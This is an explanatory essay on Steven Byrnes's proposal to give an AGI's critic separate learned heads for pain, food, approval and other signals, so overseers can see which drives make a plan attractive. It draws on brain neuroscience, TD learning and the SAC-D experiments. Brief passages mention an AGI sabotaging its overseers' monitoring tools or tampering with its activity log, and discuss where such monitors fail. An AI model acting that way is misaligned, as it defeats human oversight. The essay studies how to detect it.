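# Separate learned predictors for pain, food, approval and other innate signals as a way to read an agent's motives

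## Background on critics, innate signals and the proposal to keep them separate

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, or agent, learns from rewards and penalties. A critic is the learned part of the agent that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, an action or a plan, normally as a single number. If a critic gives a plan a value of 0.36, an observer can tell that the agent rates it above a plan valued at 0.2, but can tell very little else. The value could be the same whether the agent expected food, somebody's approval or an escape from pain.

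Some designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that could do roughly all the intellectual work people do) give the critic many outputs, each predicting a different built-in signal. To use made-up figures, the same 0.36 might then be split into 0.30 for expected food and 0.10 for expected approval, minus 0.04 for expected pain. The observer still doesn't know what the plan is, but can see that most of its appeal is food. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this arrangement as a safety measure in January 2021, in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He later gave the benefit a deliberately modest name, "ersatz interpretability".

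### Reward, value and policy

Reward is the signal that arrives when something good or bad happens, such as points in a video game, a sweet taste or a burn. Value is a forecast of reward still to come. Byrnes illustrates the difference with someone sitting downstairs who feels cold, thinks of a cozy sweater and goes up to fetch it. Nothing pleasant happens during the thirty-second climb, and the reward comes when the person puts the sweater on. Until then, only the value keeps them from turning back.

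The policy, or actor, is the learned part of an agent that proposes or selects actions or, in some designs, thoughts. An agent with both a policy and a critic has an "actor-critic" design. Byrnes compares their roles to babbling and pruning. The policy determines which options come up, and the critic's values determine which of them survive comparison. An agent is "model-based" if it also has a world-model, which is learned knowledge it can use to predict what would happen if it took a given action.

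An innate signal is a quantity that fixed, unlearned machinery computes and that is used to train a predictor. Pain is an example in animals. In a machine, an innate signal could be one term of a reward formula that a programmer wrote. A critic may have several outputs, or heads, each of which learns to predict one innate signal and is labeled with that signal's name. Whoever built the agent connected each head to its signal, so nobody has to inspect the trained network to find out which head predicts pain.

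### Two subsystems and the gap between them

Byrnes also came to think that the human brain already works in roughly this way. He argued for this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts that he began publishing in 2022 and that is also available as a preprint. Its neuroscience is based on dividing the brain into two parts.

The larger part learns from scratch. Byrnes means that its outputs start out no more useful to the animal than chance, like those of a neural network with random weights, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, puts the cortex, the striatum, the cerebellum and most of the amygdala in this category, which Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem. Together they make up more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume. The genes still supply the learning rules and the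 large-scale wiring, so the subsystem is not a blank slate, but they don't supply its content.

Byrnes calls the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are mostly hardwired and work from birth, and it has its own senses. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. In his account, the Steering Subsystem supplies the innate signals, and every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from them.

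The hardwired part of a brain or an AGI therefore needs some way to evaluate thoughts that it cannot interpret. Natural selection would favor people who find the idea of having many descendants attractive, but the genome cannot refer to that idea, because neurons come to represent it only during each person's life, and in some people none ever do. A programmer who wants an AGI to care about curing Alzheimer's disease faces the same difficulty, because the relevant concept, if the AGI has it at all, is somewhere inside an enormous unlabelled data structure that no human wrote.

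### One thought on its way round the loop

Byrnes's answer is a loop of six steps. Take a person at a desk who thinks: I'm going to eat that piece of candy.

The thought comes from what he calls the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex. He uses "thought" broadly, to include plans, memories, perceptions and anything else currently in the mind. The range of possible thoughts is vast, but the senses and the world-model limit it. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but generally cannot think they are doing it right now.

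Byrnes calls the brain's version of these heads Thought Assessors, and he guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict its own signal, such as sweet taste, arm pain, release of the stress hormone cortisol, or goosebumps, and can use any activity in the Thought Generator as evidence. The sweet-taste head can therefore respond strongly to the thought of candy before the person reaches for any, even when none is in sight.

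The outputs of all the heads for the current thought form a scorecard, which lets innate circuits respond to learned thoughts. The hypothalamus can't use the cortical pattern for "candy in the drawer" directly, because that pattern is learned and differs from person to person. But the scorecard lists predictions in a fixed order, so circuits can evolve to take it as input, whatever the thought.

In the fourth step, those circuits combine the scorecard with information from the Steering Subsystem's own senses. A high sweet-taste prediction counts for more if the person is hungry, and can count against the plan if he is nauseous. The circuits may start salivation or release a hormone, and they also produce the valence, a single good-or-bad score for the thought.

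A thought with strongly positive valence gains strength, stays in mind and can start to direct the muscles, so the hand goes to the drawer. A thought with strongly negative valence disappears, and the Thought Generator produces another. In this model, much of human decision-making consists of keeping or discarding one thought after another in this way, as when someone thinks of going to the gym and then considers the café instead.

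The sixth step is learning. If the drawer is empty, the Steering Subsystem sends back a correction, and the sweet-taste head predicts a little less sweetness next time. The Thought Generator learns too, but its target is thoughts that earn a positive valence.

One of the Thought Assessors, however, predicts valence itself, and the Steering Subsystem adopts that guess when it has no strong evidence of its own, as in the example of taking the stairs to get a sweater. The brain in Byrnes's model therefore has an ordinary single-number critic as well as a large set of specialised heads. Many of those heads predict bodily reactions such as goosebumps, which are not parts of reward.

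### How much of this other people accept

The neuroscience above is not settled, and Byrnes presents it as what he currently believes. He is unsure how far his narrower claim, that most of the brain learns from scratch, is from the mainstream, because few neuroscientists put the question in those terms. He expects support from the older "connectionist" school of brain modelling and names Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents because they hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. He also expects disagreement from people who think of the newborn cortex as something like a pretrained network.

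Byrnes's evidence is mixed in quality. Some developmental researchers argue that cortical control of movement is absent at birth and emerges over the first year and beyond, which fits his hypothesis. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades, for example, over whether infants who stick out their tongues are imitating adults or merely reacting to something interesting. Byrnes admits that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept yielding good explanations, which is a better reason for him to keep working with it than for others to believe it.

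*Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, including O'Reilly, 2021) presents a related theory and has been peer reviewed. It describes a neural network model in which areas of the cortex propose a candidate plan and other areas then make predictions about it, one plan at a time. Byrnes cites the paper for this one-at-a-time process, which it does support. It doesn't support separate predictors, because the same process could run just as well on a critic that outputs a single number.

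The safety proposal doesn't depend on the brain theory. Byrnes points out that any actor-critic agent, brain-like or not, could have a critic with many heads, and that some heads could be used only for monitoring, with no weight in the agent's choices. If his neuroscience is wrong, that weakens one argument that the design would still work in a system as capable as a person.

### From a brainstorm to "ersatz interpretability"

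The January 2021 post carried the warning "Status: brainstorming", and its author said he was no expert in reinforcement learning. The first of his two complaints about ordinary critics concerned legibility. An overseer might find out that an AGI is thinking about how to organise its own thinking. This may be a harmless attempt to think better, or it may be part of a plan to sabotage the overseer's monitoring tools. The critic's value would be high in both cases, so the overseer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

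The second complaint was that correction would be slow. Byrnes imagined an alien deleting the pleasure of being admired from someone's brain. The person's habits would not change at once. He would tell a joke, watch his friends laugh, feel nothing, and after a few such attempts stop telling jokes. Much later he might stop watching football, having never noticed that he followed it only to fit in. Similarly, an AGI would keep pursuing its old goals after its programmers removed a faulty part of its reward, perhaps for a dangerously long time. One commenter replied that an agent with a good world-model would change its plans immediately, as a mouse that knows its maze can when the reward at the end changes. Byrnes didn't quite agree, because "model-based" covers too many different algorithms for one answer to apply to all of them.

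His remedy for both problems was to stop adding up the components of reward before the agent learns from them. In *Multi-dimensional rewards*, the critic learns a separate value for each component, and the values are added together only when the agent compares options. In principle the agent behaves exactly as it would with a single reward number, but the programmers can see how much each component contributes to a value and can drop or reweight a component on the spot. Byrnes guessed that about twenty heads would add a few per cent to the computation. He still trained the policy on the total, because splitting that as well would multiply the extra computation several times over and, as far as he could see, add little safety.

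Byrnes aimed only to make the critic "less than totally useless" for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He had searched the literature very briefly and found no one who had tried the idea. Commenters soon pointed to examples, including the Horde architecture of 2011, the later method of successor features, and OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and had extra prediction heads that its developers used mostly for diagnosis. In August 2021 Byrnes added a note at the top of the post saying that he now thought the scheme practical, partly because of that literature and partly because he had concluded that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" the same thing. One difference is that every head in the 2021 scheme predicts a share of the reward and the shares add up to the total, whereas the entries on the brain's scorecard, such as goosebumps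 and cortisol, don't add up to anything.

The 2022 series named the idea and gave its most careful statement. Byrnes defines real interpretability there as the ability to look at any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing, and why and how. Ersatz interpretability (he glosses "ersatz" as a cheap, inferior imitation) answers only a fixed list of questions chosen in advance. His sample question is whether a thought involves eating, "or at least things that have been previously associated with eating". With that qualification, he concedes that a head may respond to things associated with food as well as to food itself.

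For an AGI he recommends heads of the 2021 kind, one for each innate drive's contribution to valence. A plan may be attractive because it uses a mental trick that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so on through ten more links before reaching an innate drive. He says the heads would immediately show which drives make the plan appealing, even to someone who understands none of the links. This is a much stronger claim than "better than nothing", his summary of the general idea a few paragraphs earlier. He treats whether one could trust such a reading in a very powerful system as a separate, unsolved problem. Still, the design was important to him, and he wrote in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished* that the safety-relevant aspects of brain-like AGI would have much in common with an actor-critic agent whose value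 function has many dimensions.

### The 2026 revision and the two open questions

When Byrnes revised the series in January 2026, he kept the passage on ersatz interpretability but deleted a neighbouring one, which had argued that brains mix up final goals with the means to them. He now considered everything in the deleted passage wrong, confused or redundant. A version of its argument had been part of his first complaint in 2021. The deletion matters little, since one can ask which drive makes a plan attractive without deciding whether the plan is an end or a means.

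The revision also added a warning about interpretability in general. Byrnes explains in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that he had talked to a number of people who regarded it as a silver bullet. He gives four reasons for doubt. Some learned knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of small heuristics of a charismatic salesperson. Understanding one entry in the world-model may take careful study, and there will be millions more. A brain-like AGI would keep learning as it ran, so an earlier analysis might no longer hold. And a company that kept pausing its system for inspection would lose to "the more careless firm down the block".

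Separate heads handle three of these fairly well. They let people read what the salesperson expects to get without having to describe the salesperson's heuristics. The designer decides how many heads there are. Reading them requires no pause, and if the 2021 guess about overhead is anywhere near right, a careless competitor would gain little by leaving them out. Continual learning is harder to handle. The heads keep learning, and the concepts they draw on shift, but each label stays the same because it records only which signal trained the head. So the first question about the approach is whether the labels are still accurate after the agent has learned a great deal.

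The second question is whether the agent's behaviour follows the heads' predictions. Byrnes chose not to divide the policy, which learns from total reward, and he accepted that an agent might sometimes act out of habit, without evaluating the thought behind the action. He expected this to be tolerable because, he argued, an AGI is dangerous when it comes up with clever new plans, and such planning would almost certainly use the critic. If that is wrong, an overseer could have a scorecard on which every label is accurate and still be unable to tell why the agent acted as it did.

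## How one predictor is trained on one signal

Whether a head's label stays accurate depends on how the head learns. Byrnes explains the learning process through flinching, a simpler case than food or approval. If a golfer keeps hearing someone yell "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face, he will soon start to flinch at the yell.

Byrnes calls the circuit that learns to do this a short-term predictor, and every head in his model contains one. It has three connections to the rest of the brain. The context lines carry anything that might help with the prediction, such as sounds, sights or the knowledge that one is playing golf. The output is the prediction, which in this case also triggers the flinch. The supervisory signal arrives a moment later and indicates what the output should have been.

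The error is the supervisory signal minus the output. If the ball hits the golfer and he didn't flinch, the error is positive, and the learning algorithm strengthens the connections from the context lines that were active just before the blow. If he flinches and no ball comes, the error is negative and the algorithm weakens them. Suppose a blow counts as 1 and the algorithm corrects half the error each time. The output at the yell then goes from 0 to 0.5 after the first blow, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. Nobody has to pick out the useful context in advance. The grass is green whether or not a ball is coming, so its color ends up with little influence on the output.

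*Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* pairs the output "blink now!" with a later signal, "you shoulda blinked!" The later signal comes too late to protect the golfer's face, but a hardwired circuit can send it without any knowledge of golf, because the ball has already hit. Byrnes calls this "ground truth in hindsight". One reader asked him how the scorecard could be useful if its entries start out as noise. He compared the predictors to teaching assistants who begin by marking at random, and the Steering Subsystem to professors who step in when a mark is badly wrong. The set of predictors is fixed from the start, and he gave the example that everyone has one for goosebumps but nobody has one for debt.

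Each head is trained by supervised learning, in which the error has a direction as well as a size. In reinforcement learning, a reward indicates only how well things went, so the agent must find out by trial and error what would have gone better. A policy learns to get more reward, while a head learns to match its own signal, even when another output would have brought more reward. People can't salivate or dilate their pupils on command the way they can wiggle a thumb. Byrnes takes this as a hint that such responses have their own supervisory signals, which the person's wishes can affect only indirectly.

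### From a fraction of a second to several minutes

A third of a second's warning is enough for a flinch, but digestion goes faster if the body starts making enzymes well before a meal. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, the fifth post of Byrnes's series, adds a loop and a switch to the same circuit to give this longer warning.

The head now predicts how much digestive enzyme the animal needs, and hardwired circuitry sits between the head and the glands. Most of the time this circuitry is in "defer-to-predictor mode", where it sends the head's output to the glands and back to the head as the supervisory signal. In "override mode", it sends its own value to both instead. It does this to raise production when the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, and to lower production when it has gone on for a long time with no sign of food.

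Byrnes first considers a worm-like creature that digs in the seabed for many minutes while nothing around it changes. Because the context is constant, the predictor's output is constant too. As long as the circuitry defers to the predictor, the supervisory signal is a copy of that output, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing. It learns only when the circuitry overrides it, which is rare. Some overrides push the output up and others push it down, and learning continues until the two balance, at which point enzyme production in that situation is about right.

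Byrnes's human example comes from *Feeling Great*, David Burns's book about psychotherapy. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a drama teacher cured him by having him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder. He was terrified for well over ten minutes. Then the fear suddenly went, and afterwards he loved working up near the stage lights. In Byrnes's reading, the boy's fear heads received the same context throughout and kept producing the same output, until an innate circuit shut down a stress response that was wasting energy. This override produced an error that changed the heads. Byrnes calls the story "speculation piled on top of speculation", although he thinks it is right.

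The ladder example also shows how reading the heads can mislead. The fear heads were wrong for all those minutes, even though their error was zero. In defer-to-predictor mode, a head is trained on its own output, so a false prediction can persist until the hardwired circuitry overrides it. The label on such a head is only as reliable as the overrides the head has received, and only for the kinds of situation in which they occurred.

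When the context changes, a head can learn without an override. Suppose someone smells onions frying, sits down at the table and eats. On the first evening, the food triggers an override that raises the output for sitting at the table. On the second evening, the output jumps when the person sits down after smelling the onions. Because the circuitry is deferring, it sends this higher output back as the correct answer for the moment before, so the smell of onions now starts enzyme production too. Each correction reaches back only a fraction of a second, but corrections build on one another. Byrnes estimates that a head whose circuitry regularly defers for ten minutes at a stretch can learn to anticipate events up to ten minutes away.

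Learning can sometimes skip the intermediate moments. During the trip upstairs for the sweater, the stairs and the drawer are each present only briefly, but the idea of the sweater stays in mind throughout. Because that idea is part of the context, one correction can connect it directly to the pleasure of putting the sweater on.

Many readers struggled with this toy model, as Byrnes acknowledges in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, and he has since added some preliminaries to help them. He has worked through the model in his head but never simulated it. One reader spotted a possible flaw. If a head predicts 0.3 seconds ahead and its own output is used as the correct answer, an output that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds would match itself exactly and produce no error. Byrnes agreed but doubted that such an oscillation would develop, because the connections would change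 too slowly, and he pointed out that nobody has goosebumps that come and go several times a second. He may well be right, but simulating the model would test this better than reasoning about it.

### The update rule, with food and pain

Reinforcement learning has a close relative of this circuit in temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, which also uses the critic's next prediction to correct its previous one. For a critic with several heads, the update is:

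V_i(s) ← V_i(s) + α[r_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s)]

Here *i* identifies the head, for example food or pain. The agent has just moved from state *s* to state *s′*. V_i(s) is what head *i* predicted at *s*, and r_i is the amount of signal *i* that arrived during the move. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes a signal count for less the further off it is. The target is r_i + γV_i(s′), which is the signal the agent has just received plus the head's discounted prediction from *s′* onward. The error is the target minus the old prediction, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error the update corrects. The arrow means that the result replaces the old V_i(s).

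The rule for training one head doesn't use any other head's prediction or signal. That is why Byrnes could say in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that ordinary TD learning works just as well on a list of rewards as on a single one.

In a simple example, an agent always moves from A to B to C and then to the end. It suffers a pain of 0.5 between B and C and gets food worth 1 on the last move. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the food head settles at 1 for C, since the food comes on the next move, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for B, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A. The pain head settles at 0 for C, where the pain is already over, 0.5 for B, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for A. A critic with a single output would learn only one combined value for each state.

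| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food head | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Pain head | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Food minus pain | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The heads are informative even before their predictions settle. Suppose every prediction starts at zero and α is 0.5. After one run, the pain head predicts 0.25 at B and the food head predicts 0.5 at C, while both still predict zero at A. After the second run, the pain head's prediction at A has risen to about 0.11, but the food head's is still zero because the food is one step further away and its prediction takes one more run to reach A. The total at A is therefore negative, and it stays negative through the fourth run, although it eventually settles at 0.36. An agent that was free to avoid A might do so and never learn that the total there becomes positive. The separate heads show that the total is negative because the pain prediction at A has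 grown sooner than the food prediction, which the total alone would not show.

A head's output shows which signal is predicted, but even with perfect training it combines the signal's amount, timing and probability into one number. The food head's 0.81 at A stands for certain food on the third move, but an 81 per cent chance of the same food on the next move would give the same reading.

### The next event or the sum of all events

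A head's label means something different in TD learning than in Byrnes's circuit. TD learning adds the new signal to the next prediction, so the head learns to predict the discounted sum of all future signals. Byrnes's switch selects either the override or the prediction, so the head learns to predict the value of the next override, whenever it arrives. If two equal meals are coming, the TD head predicts roughly two meals' worth of food and the head in Byrnes's circuit predicts one.

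Predicting the next reward sometimes gives the same result as predicting the sum of future rewards. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, got a single reward at the end of each game, for winning or losing, so the next reward and the sum were the same. Work on reinforcement learning uses sums, but Byrnes suspects that the brain is closer to a switch, which predicts the next reward. If he stubs his toe and it hurts for 40 seconds, he doesn't regard that as twice as bad as 20 seconds, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which it had been. He grants that a summing system could give the same result with a more complicated reward, and he doesn't think the choice matters much for his overall theory.

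For valence, however, switching changes what "reward" has to mean. In the food-and-pain example, the pain comes first, so a switching valence head that predicted only the next pleasant or unpleasant sensation would give A a value of −0.5, and the animal would turn back before reaching the food. Byrnes avoids this by letting the ground truth for valence reflect the animal's prospects as well as its present state, so pain on the way to a good meal need not make the valence negative. This definition is sensible, but it makes the supervisory signal for valence far more complex than "pain" or "sweet taste", and an observer would have to know what went into it. The engineering work on separate heads uses sums, whose components are easier to interpret.

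### One network with many outputs

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI tested the idea on simulated robots and spacecraft. They were interested in debugging. An agent can fail to learn for many reasons, and the usual methods give engineers so little idea which one applies that they work by trial and error.

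The method resembles Byrnes's 2021 scheme and suits many actor-critic algorithms. Each of the critic's outputs learns from its own component of the reward through the algorithm's usual update. The algorithm then adds the outputs, optionally weighted, before improving the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that the weighted sum equals the ordinary value.

Their critic evaluates actions as well as states. Q_i(s, a) is the predicted future total of component *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The training target is r_i + γQ_i(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the current policy would take there. This is the same target as in the food-and-pain example, except that it includes actions.

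SAC-D applies the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that the agent doesn't settle too early on one strategy. SAC-D treats the bonus as one more component with its own head. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the reward already has nine components, including penalties for crashing and for using the main engine, and a reward for each leg that touches the ground. With the bonus added, SAC-D's critic has ten heads.

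MacGlashan and colleagues compared their versions with ordinary SAC in eight environments, training ten agents per method in each. The environments were Lunar Lander and seven tasks in which simulated bodies walk, run or hop. All eight already computed their rewards as sums, so the team only had to expose the parts. They kept the settings that other researchers had published for SAC, which if anything favoured SAC.

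The plain recipe did significantly worse than SAC, partly because of how it applied SAC's safeguard against overoptimism. A policy trained to choose highly valued actions tends to choose those that the critic overrates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. The plain recipe took the lower estimate for each head separately, which is too pessimistic. Suppose one critic predicts 0.9 for food and −0.5 for pain, a total of 0.4, while the other predicts 0.7 and −0.2, a total of 0.5. SAC would use 0.4. Taking the lower figure for each head gives 0.7 and −0.5, a total of 0.2, which is below both critics' totals. The fix was to use all the heads of whichever critic had the lower total.

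The other cause was interference during learning. The heads share most of a network, so a change that reduces one head's error can increase another's. If one error is much larger than the rest, it can dominate the training. To address this, the team used an existing method, CAGrad (Conflict-Averse Gradient descent). At every step, it reweights the heads' corrections to help whichever head would otherwise improve least.

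With both repairs, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its scores varied more. It was clearly better on a version of the two-legged walking task with obstacles. The team suspected that this was an artefact of running data collection and training on separate machines, so they repeated the comparison with the two processes synchronized, and SAC-D was still ahead after a million updates. They make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain. Byrnes had guessed in 2021 that splitting the reward would make the critic more accurate by giving the network a big hint about how the reward works. On this evidence, the hint sometimes helps, but only after the interference is fixed.

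Interference can be severe, as it was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where SAC-D with the first repair but not CAGrad did worse than every other method. Even an untrained ant rarely fails in a way that ends the episode, so the critic had few examples of such endings to learn from. When one did occur, all future progress, effort and reward for staying healthy disappeared at once, and each head made a very large error. In a critic with one output, some of these errors may cancel, because lost progress is bad and saved effort is good. In a test of this explanation, removing the endings from the task closed most of the gap between SAC-D and SAC.

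The policy needs only an accurate total, and errors in individual heads can cancel out and leave the total accurate. Good benchmark performance is therefore weak evidence that each head predicts the component it is labeled with well. The team did find some heads in Lunar Lander whose predictions were plainly faulty.

The repairs also slow training. On the walking task with obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps a second, SAC-D without CAGrad ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. The first drop, about 18 per cent with five heads, is larger than the few per cent Byrnes guessed for a critic with twenty. He reasoned that the outputs are a tiny part of a large network. These networks were small, so a larger system might come closer to his figure. But the version that matched SAC across the board was nearly seven times slower than SAC, which would matter to a company racing its competitors. MacGlashan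 and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser for the extra calculation and think a faster one could be found. They also suggest that careful task design, especially of how episodes end, might make CAGrad unnecessary.

### Heads that only monitor

SAC-D trains each head on an unweighted target and applies the component's weight only when it adds up the heads. A designer can therefore set the weight to zero and keep training the head. This monitoring-only head predicts how much of its signal the agent's behaviour will bring about, while the agent chooses on other grounds. Someone worried that an AGI might tamper with its records could train such a head on interruptions to the activity log, without rewarding or penalising those interruptions.

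One commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards* pointed to the appendix where Berner and colleagues (2019) discuss OpenAI Five's diagnostic heads. These heads show, at least, that the developers of a large game-playing system found extra predictions useful for their own information.

Horde, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011, also learns many predictions side by side. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that each of its predictions is off-policy, because it assumes a separate policy that pursues only that prediction's own goal, whereas each head in SAC-D is on-policy and predicts what will happen under the agent's actual policy.

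To see why this matters, suppose the agent in the earlier example can now leave at B by a side exit, where there is neither pain nor food. Going on to C is worth 0.4 and leaving is worth 0, so the agent goes on, and an on-policy pain head at B still reads 0.5. An off-policy head that predicts pain under the policy that minimises it reads 0, because the agent could take the exit. Both heads are correct and both could be labelled "pain", but only the on-policy head predicts the pain that the agent is about to suffer. The off-policy head shows that the pain is avoidable, which may also be useful to know.

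Even a head with zero weight can affect the agent if it shares a network with the others. Training it changes the shared layers, which also feed the heads with nonzero weight. The effect may be good, since extra predictions sometimes help a network learn useful features, but adding a head only to monitor the agent could change the behaviour being monitored. A designer can prevent this by giving the monitor its own network or by stopping its corrections from reaching the shared layers. A separate network takes more compute to run, and a head that cannot adjust the shared layers can use only the features they learned for other purposes.

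If the food head contributes 0.9 to a plan's value, food is part of what makes the plan attractive to the agent. A monitoring-only head has zero weight in that value, so the overseer learns only about a likely consequence of the plan from its prediction. If it predicts that a plan will interrupt the activity log, the overseer still has to find out whether the agent chose the plan for that reason.

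## Where the labels come from

The earlier examples assumed the signals that the food and pain heads learn from. In a real brain or machine, something has to compute each signal without using the concepts that the agent will learn later. This is fairly easy for pain and food but much harder for social approval, because "this person thinks well of me" is itself a learned concept.

### Pain and food

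Pain has its own types of nerve and spinal pathways, so a circuit can correct the pain predictor without any information about what caused the injury.

Food needs more machinery than pain because the brainstem processes taste, while the hypothalamus tracks whether the animal needs to eat. Byrnes describes part of this system in a comment on *Social drives 2* (2025), his post about the desire for approval. One group of neurons is active when the animal is hungry and a nearby group when it is full, and each inhibits the other. The hunger neurons also raise the animal's tolerance for pain, so the pain signal may depend somewhat on hunger.

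No part of this system detects food as such. A diet drink tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy, so when a head responds to one, the label "sweet taste" would be accurate and the label "food" would not. Byrnes warns that everyday words for feelings never match brainstem signals perfectly. For pain and food the mismatch is small, and an engineer who knew the wiring could choose a narrower label.

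### Signals that stand in for something else

The mismatch grows when a label names something in the world. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes gives the example of a brainstem circuit that reacts to skittering spiders. It responds to fairly simple patterns of shape and motion, so it also reacts to centipedes and harmless spiders, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. The label "venomous-spider detector" describes why the circuit evolved, but a head that learns from the circuit predicts when it will fire, including when it fires at centipedes.

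Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals. In the magazine Asterisk, he explains that survival and reproduction don't work as rewards, because an animal that learned only from them would die or fail to mate before it had learned anything. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards, which differ between species, for things like warmth, play and exploration. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks. If so, a beaver's predictor for that reward would show that a plan involved sticks, but an observer would have to work out the connection with dams.

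Marblestone cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put many special-purpose signals there, although a count of cell types doesn't show what any of them computes.

### How a hardwired circuit could detect approval

Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, which in Byrnes's theory requires a negative signal from the Steering Subsystem. But the Steering Subsystem has no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Knowing roughly where in the cortex social information is would not help either. Hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute may cause a very different reaction from hearing that Fang does, yet both thoughts consist of the same kinds of data. Cognitive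 scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's solution starts with fixed circuits that detect a face, a human voice or a human way of walking. These circuits switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). A head learns to predict the flag, and its output can also switch the flag on, so thinking of an absent friend can do so too.

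The flag carries no information about how the other person feels. The circuit gets that from a head that has learned about the observer's own feelings. Suppose a man works for a tyrannical boss called Zoe. In Byrnes's model, he has two heads for physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with stress or excitement. One uses what he sees as its context and learns only while he is paying attention to it. Meetings with Zoe are stressful, so this visual head responds when she walks in. The other uses his cortex's model of how his body feels, and learns only while he is paying attention to his body. It learns an almost trivial association, that feeling stressed goes with being stressed.

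This bodily head becomes useful when the flag comes on. For a fraction of a second, the flag turns the man's attention away from his own body, so his cortex's model of feelings no longer has to match his actual heartbeat. The model instead settles on whatever feeling fits his other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If she seems stressed, the bodily head's output rises, and the hardwired circuitry can use that rise as information about her. The head keeps its original meaning because it doesn't learn while his attention is off his own body.

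A similar head for pleasure allows the Steering Subsystem to compute "this person seems pleased" from the flag and one entry on the scorecard. Two further quantities determine what happens next. One runs from friend to enemy, and it makes another person's pleasure feel good if she is a friend and bad if she is an enemy. The other is the man's own arousal on noticing her, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes explains all this with diagrams, but the simplest arithmetic version would be:

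reward = c × a × f × p

Here c is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, a is arousal from 0 to 1, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. In an invented example, let p = 0.5 and f = 0.4. If the other person is Zoe and arousal is 0.9, the reward is 0.18. For a neighbour whom the man likes equally well, with arousal at 0.2, the reward is 0.04.

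The circuit described so far produces compassion and spite, and its formula doesn't include what Zoe thinks of the man. Byrnes argues that the same circuit is enough to produce the desire for approval. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with him, turns to face him or says "hey", and at those moments that person is almost always thinking about him. The reward therefore tends to come when Zoe is pleased while thinking about him, so he learns to want that.

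### What an approval head would predict

If this account is right, the training signal for approval depends on the outputs of other heads, so their errors carry over into it. Suppose Zoe is smiling only out of politeness and p should have been −0.3. The reward should have been about −0.11, but the circuit still produces 0.18, so a head that had predicted 0.18 would register no error. The man may discover his mistake at his next performance review, but only because his cortex can work out what the review implies about the smile, whereas a mistaken prediction of pain can be corrected without such interpretation.

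| Signal | What sensors detect | What corrects a wrong prediction | Where the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Injury to the body | The signal from the nerves | Hunger may dull the signal |
| Food | Taste and the need to eat | Taste, then the change in hunger | A diet drink |
| Approval | Faces, voices, eye contact | Largely a learned estimate of another person's feelings | A polite smile |

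Byrnes gives an example of the circuit registering approval where there was none. He knows a nerdy eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video-game victory. In a conversation Byrnes invented to show what the boy is like, he watches, says he still doesn't care and walks away, and the boy beams and thanks him. The boy loves the game, and people assume by default that others feel what they would feel. The circuit can also miss real disapproval, for example when a person isn't paying attention to the critic, or regards him as unimportant or as an enemy.

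The approval signal can fire when nobody else is present. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he suspects he is faintly imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He wouldn't be surprised if some people triggered a little imagined approval in this way 10,000 times a day. A high reading on an approval head therefore doesn't imply that the agent expects anybody to find out about its plan.

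The label would have another problem even if every input were accurate. *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four streams. Sympathy and approval concern friends, and schadenfreude and provocation concern enemies. The streams in each pair differ in whether the other person is thinking about oneself. These streams are names for clusters of situations in which one circuit fires, and the circuit has no separate output for each. An observer could distinguish friends from enemies by reading *f*, but no variable in the circuit records whether the other person has the agent in mind, so a head that learned from this circuit would predict sympathy and approval together. The mixture would also vary between individuals. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who barely reacts to people in the background but reacts reliably to eye contact, and so grows up wanting admiration more than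 she wants others to be happy.

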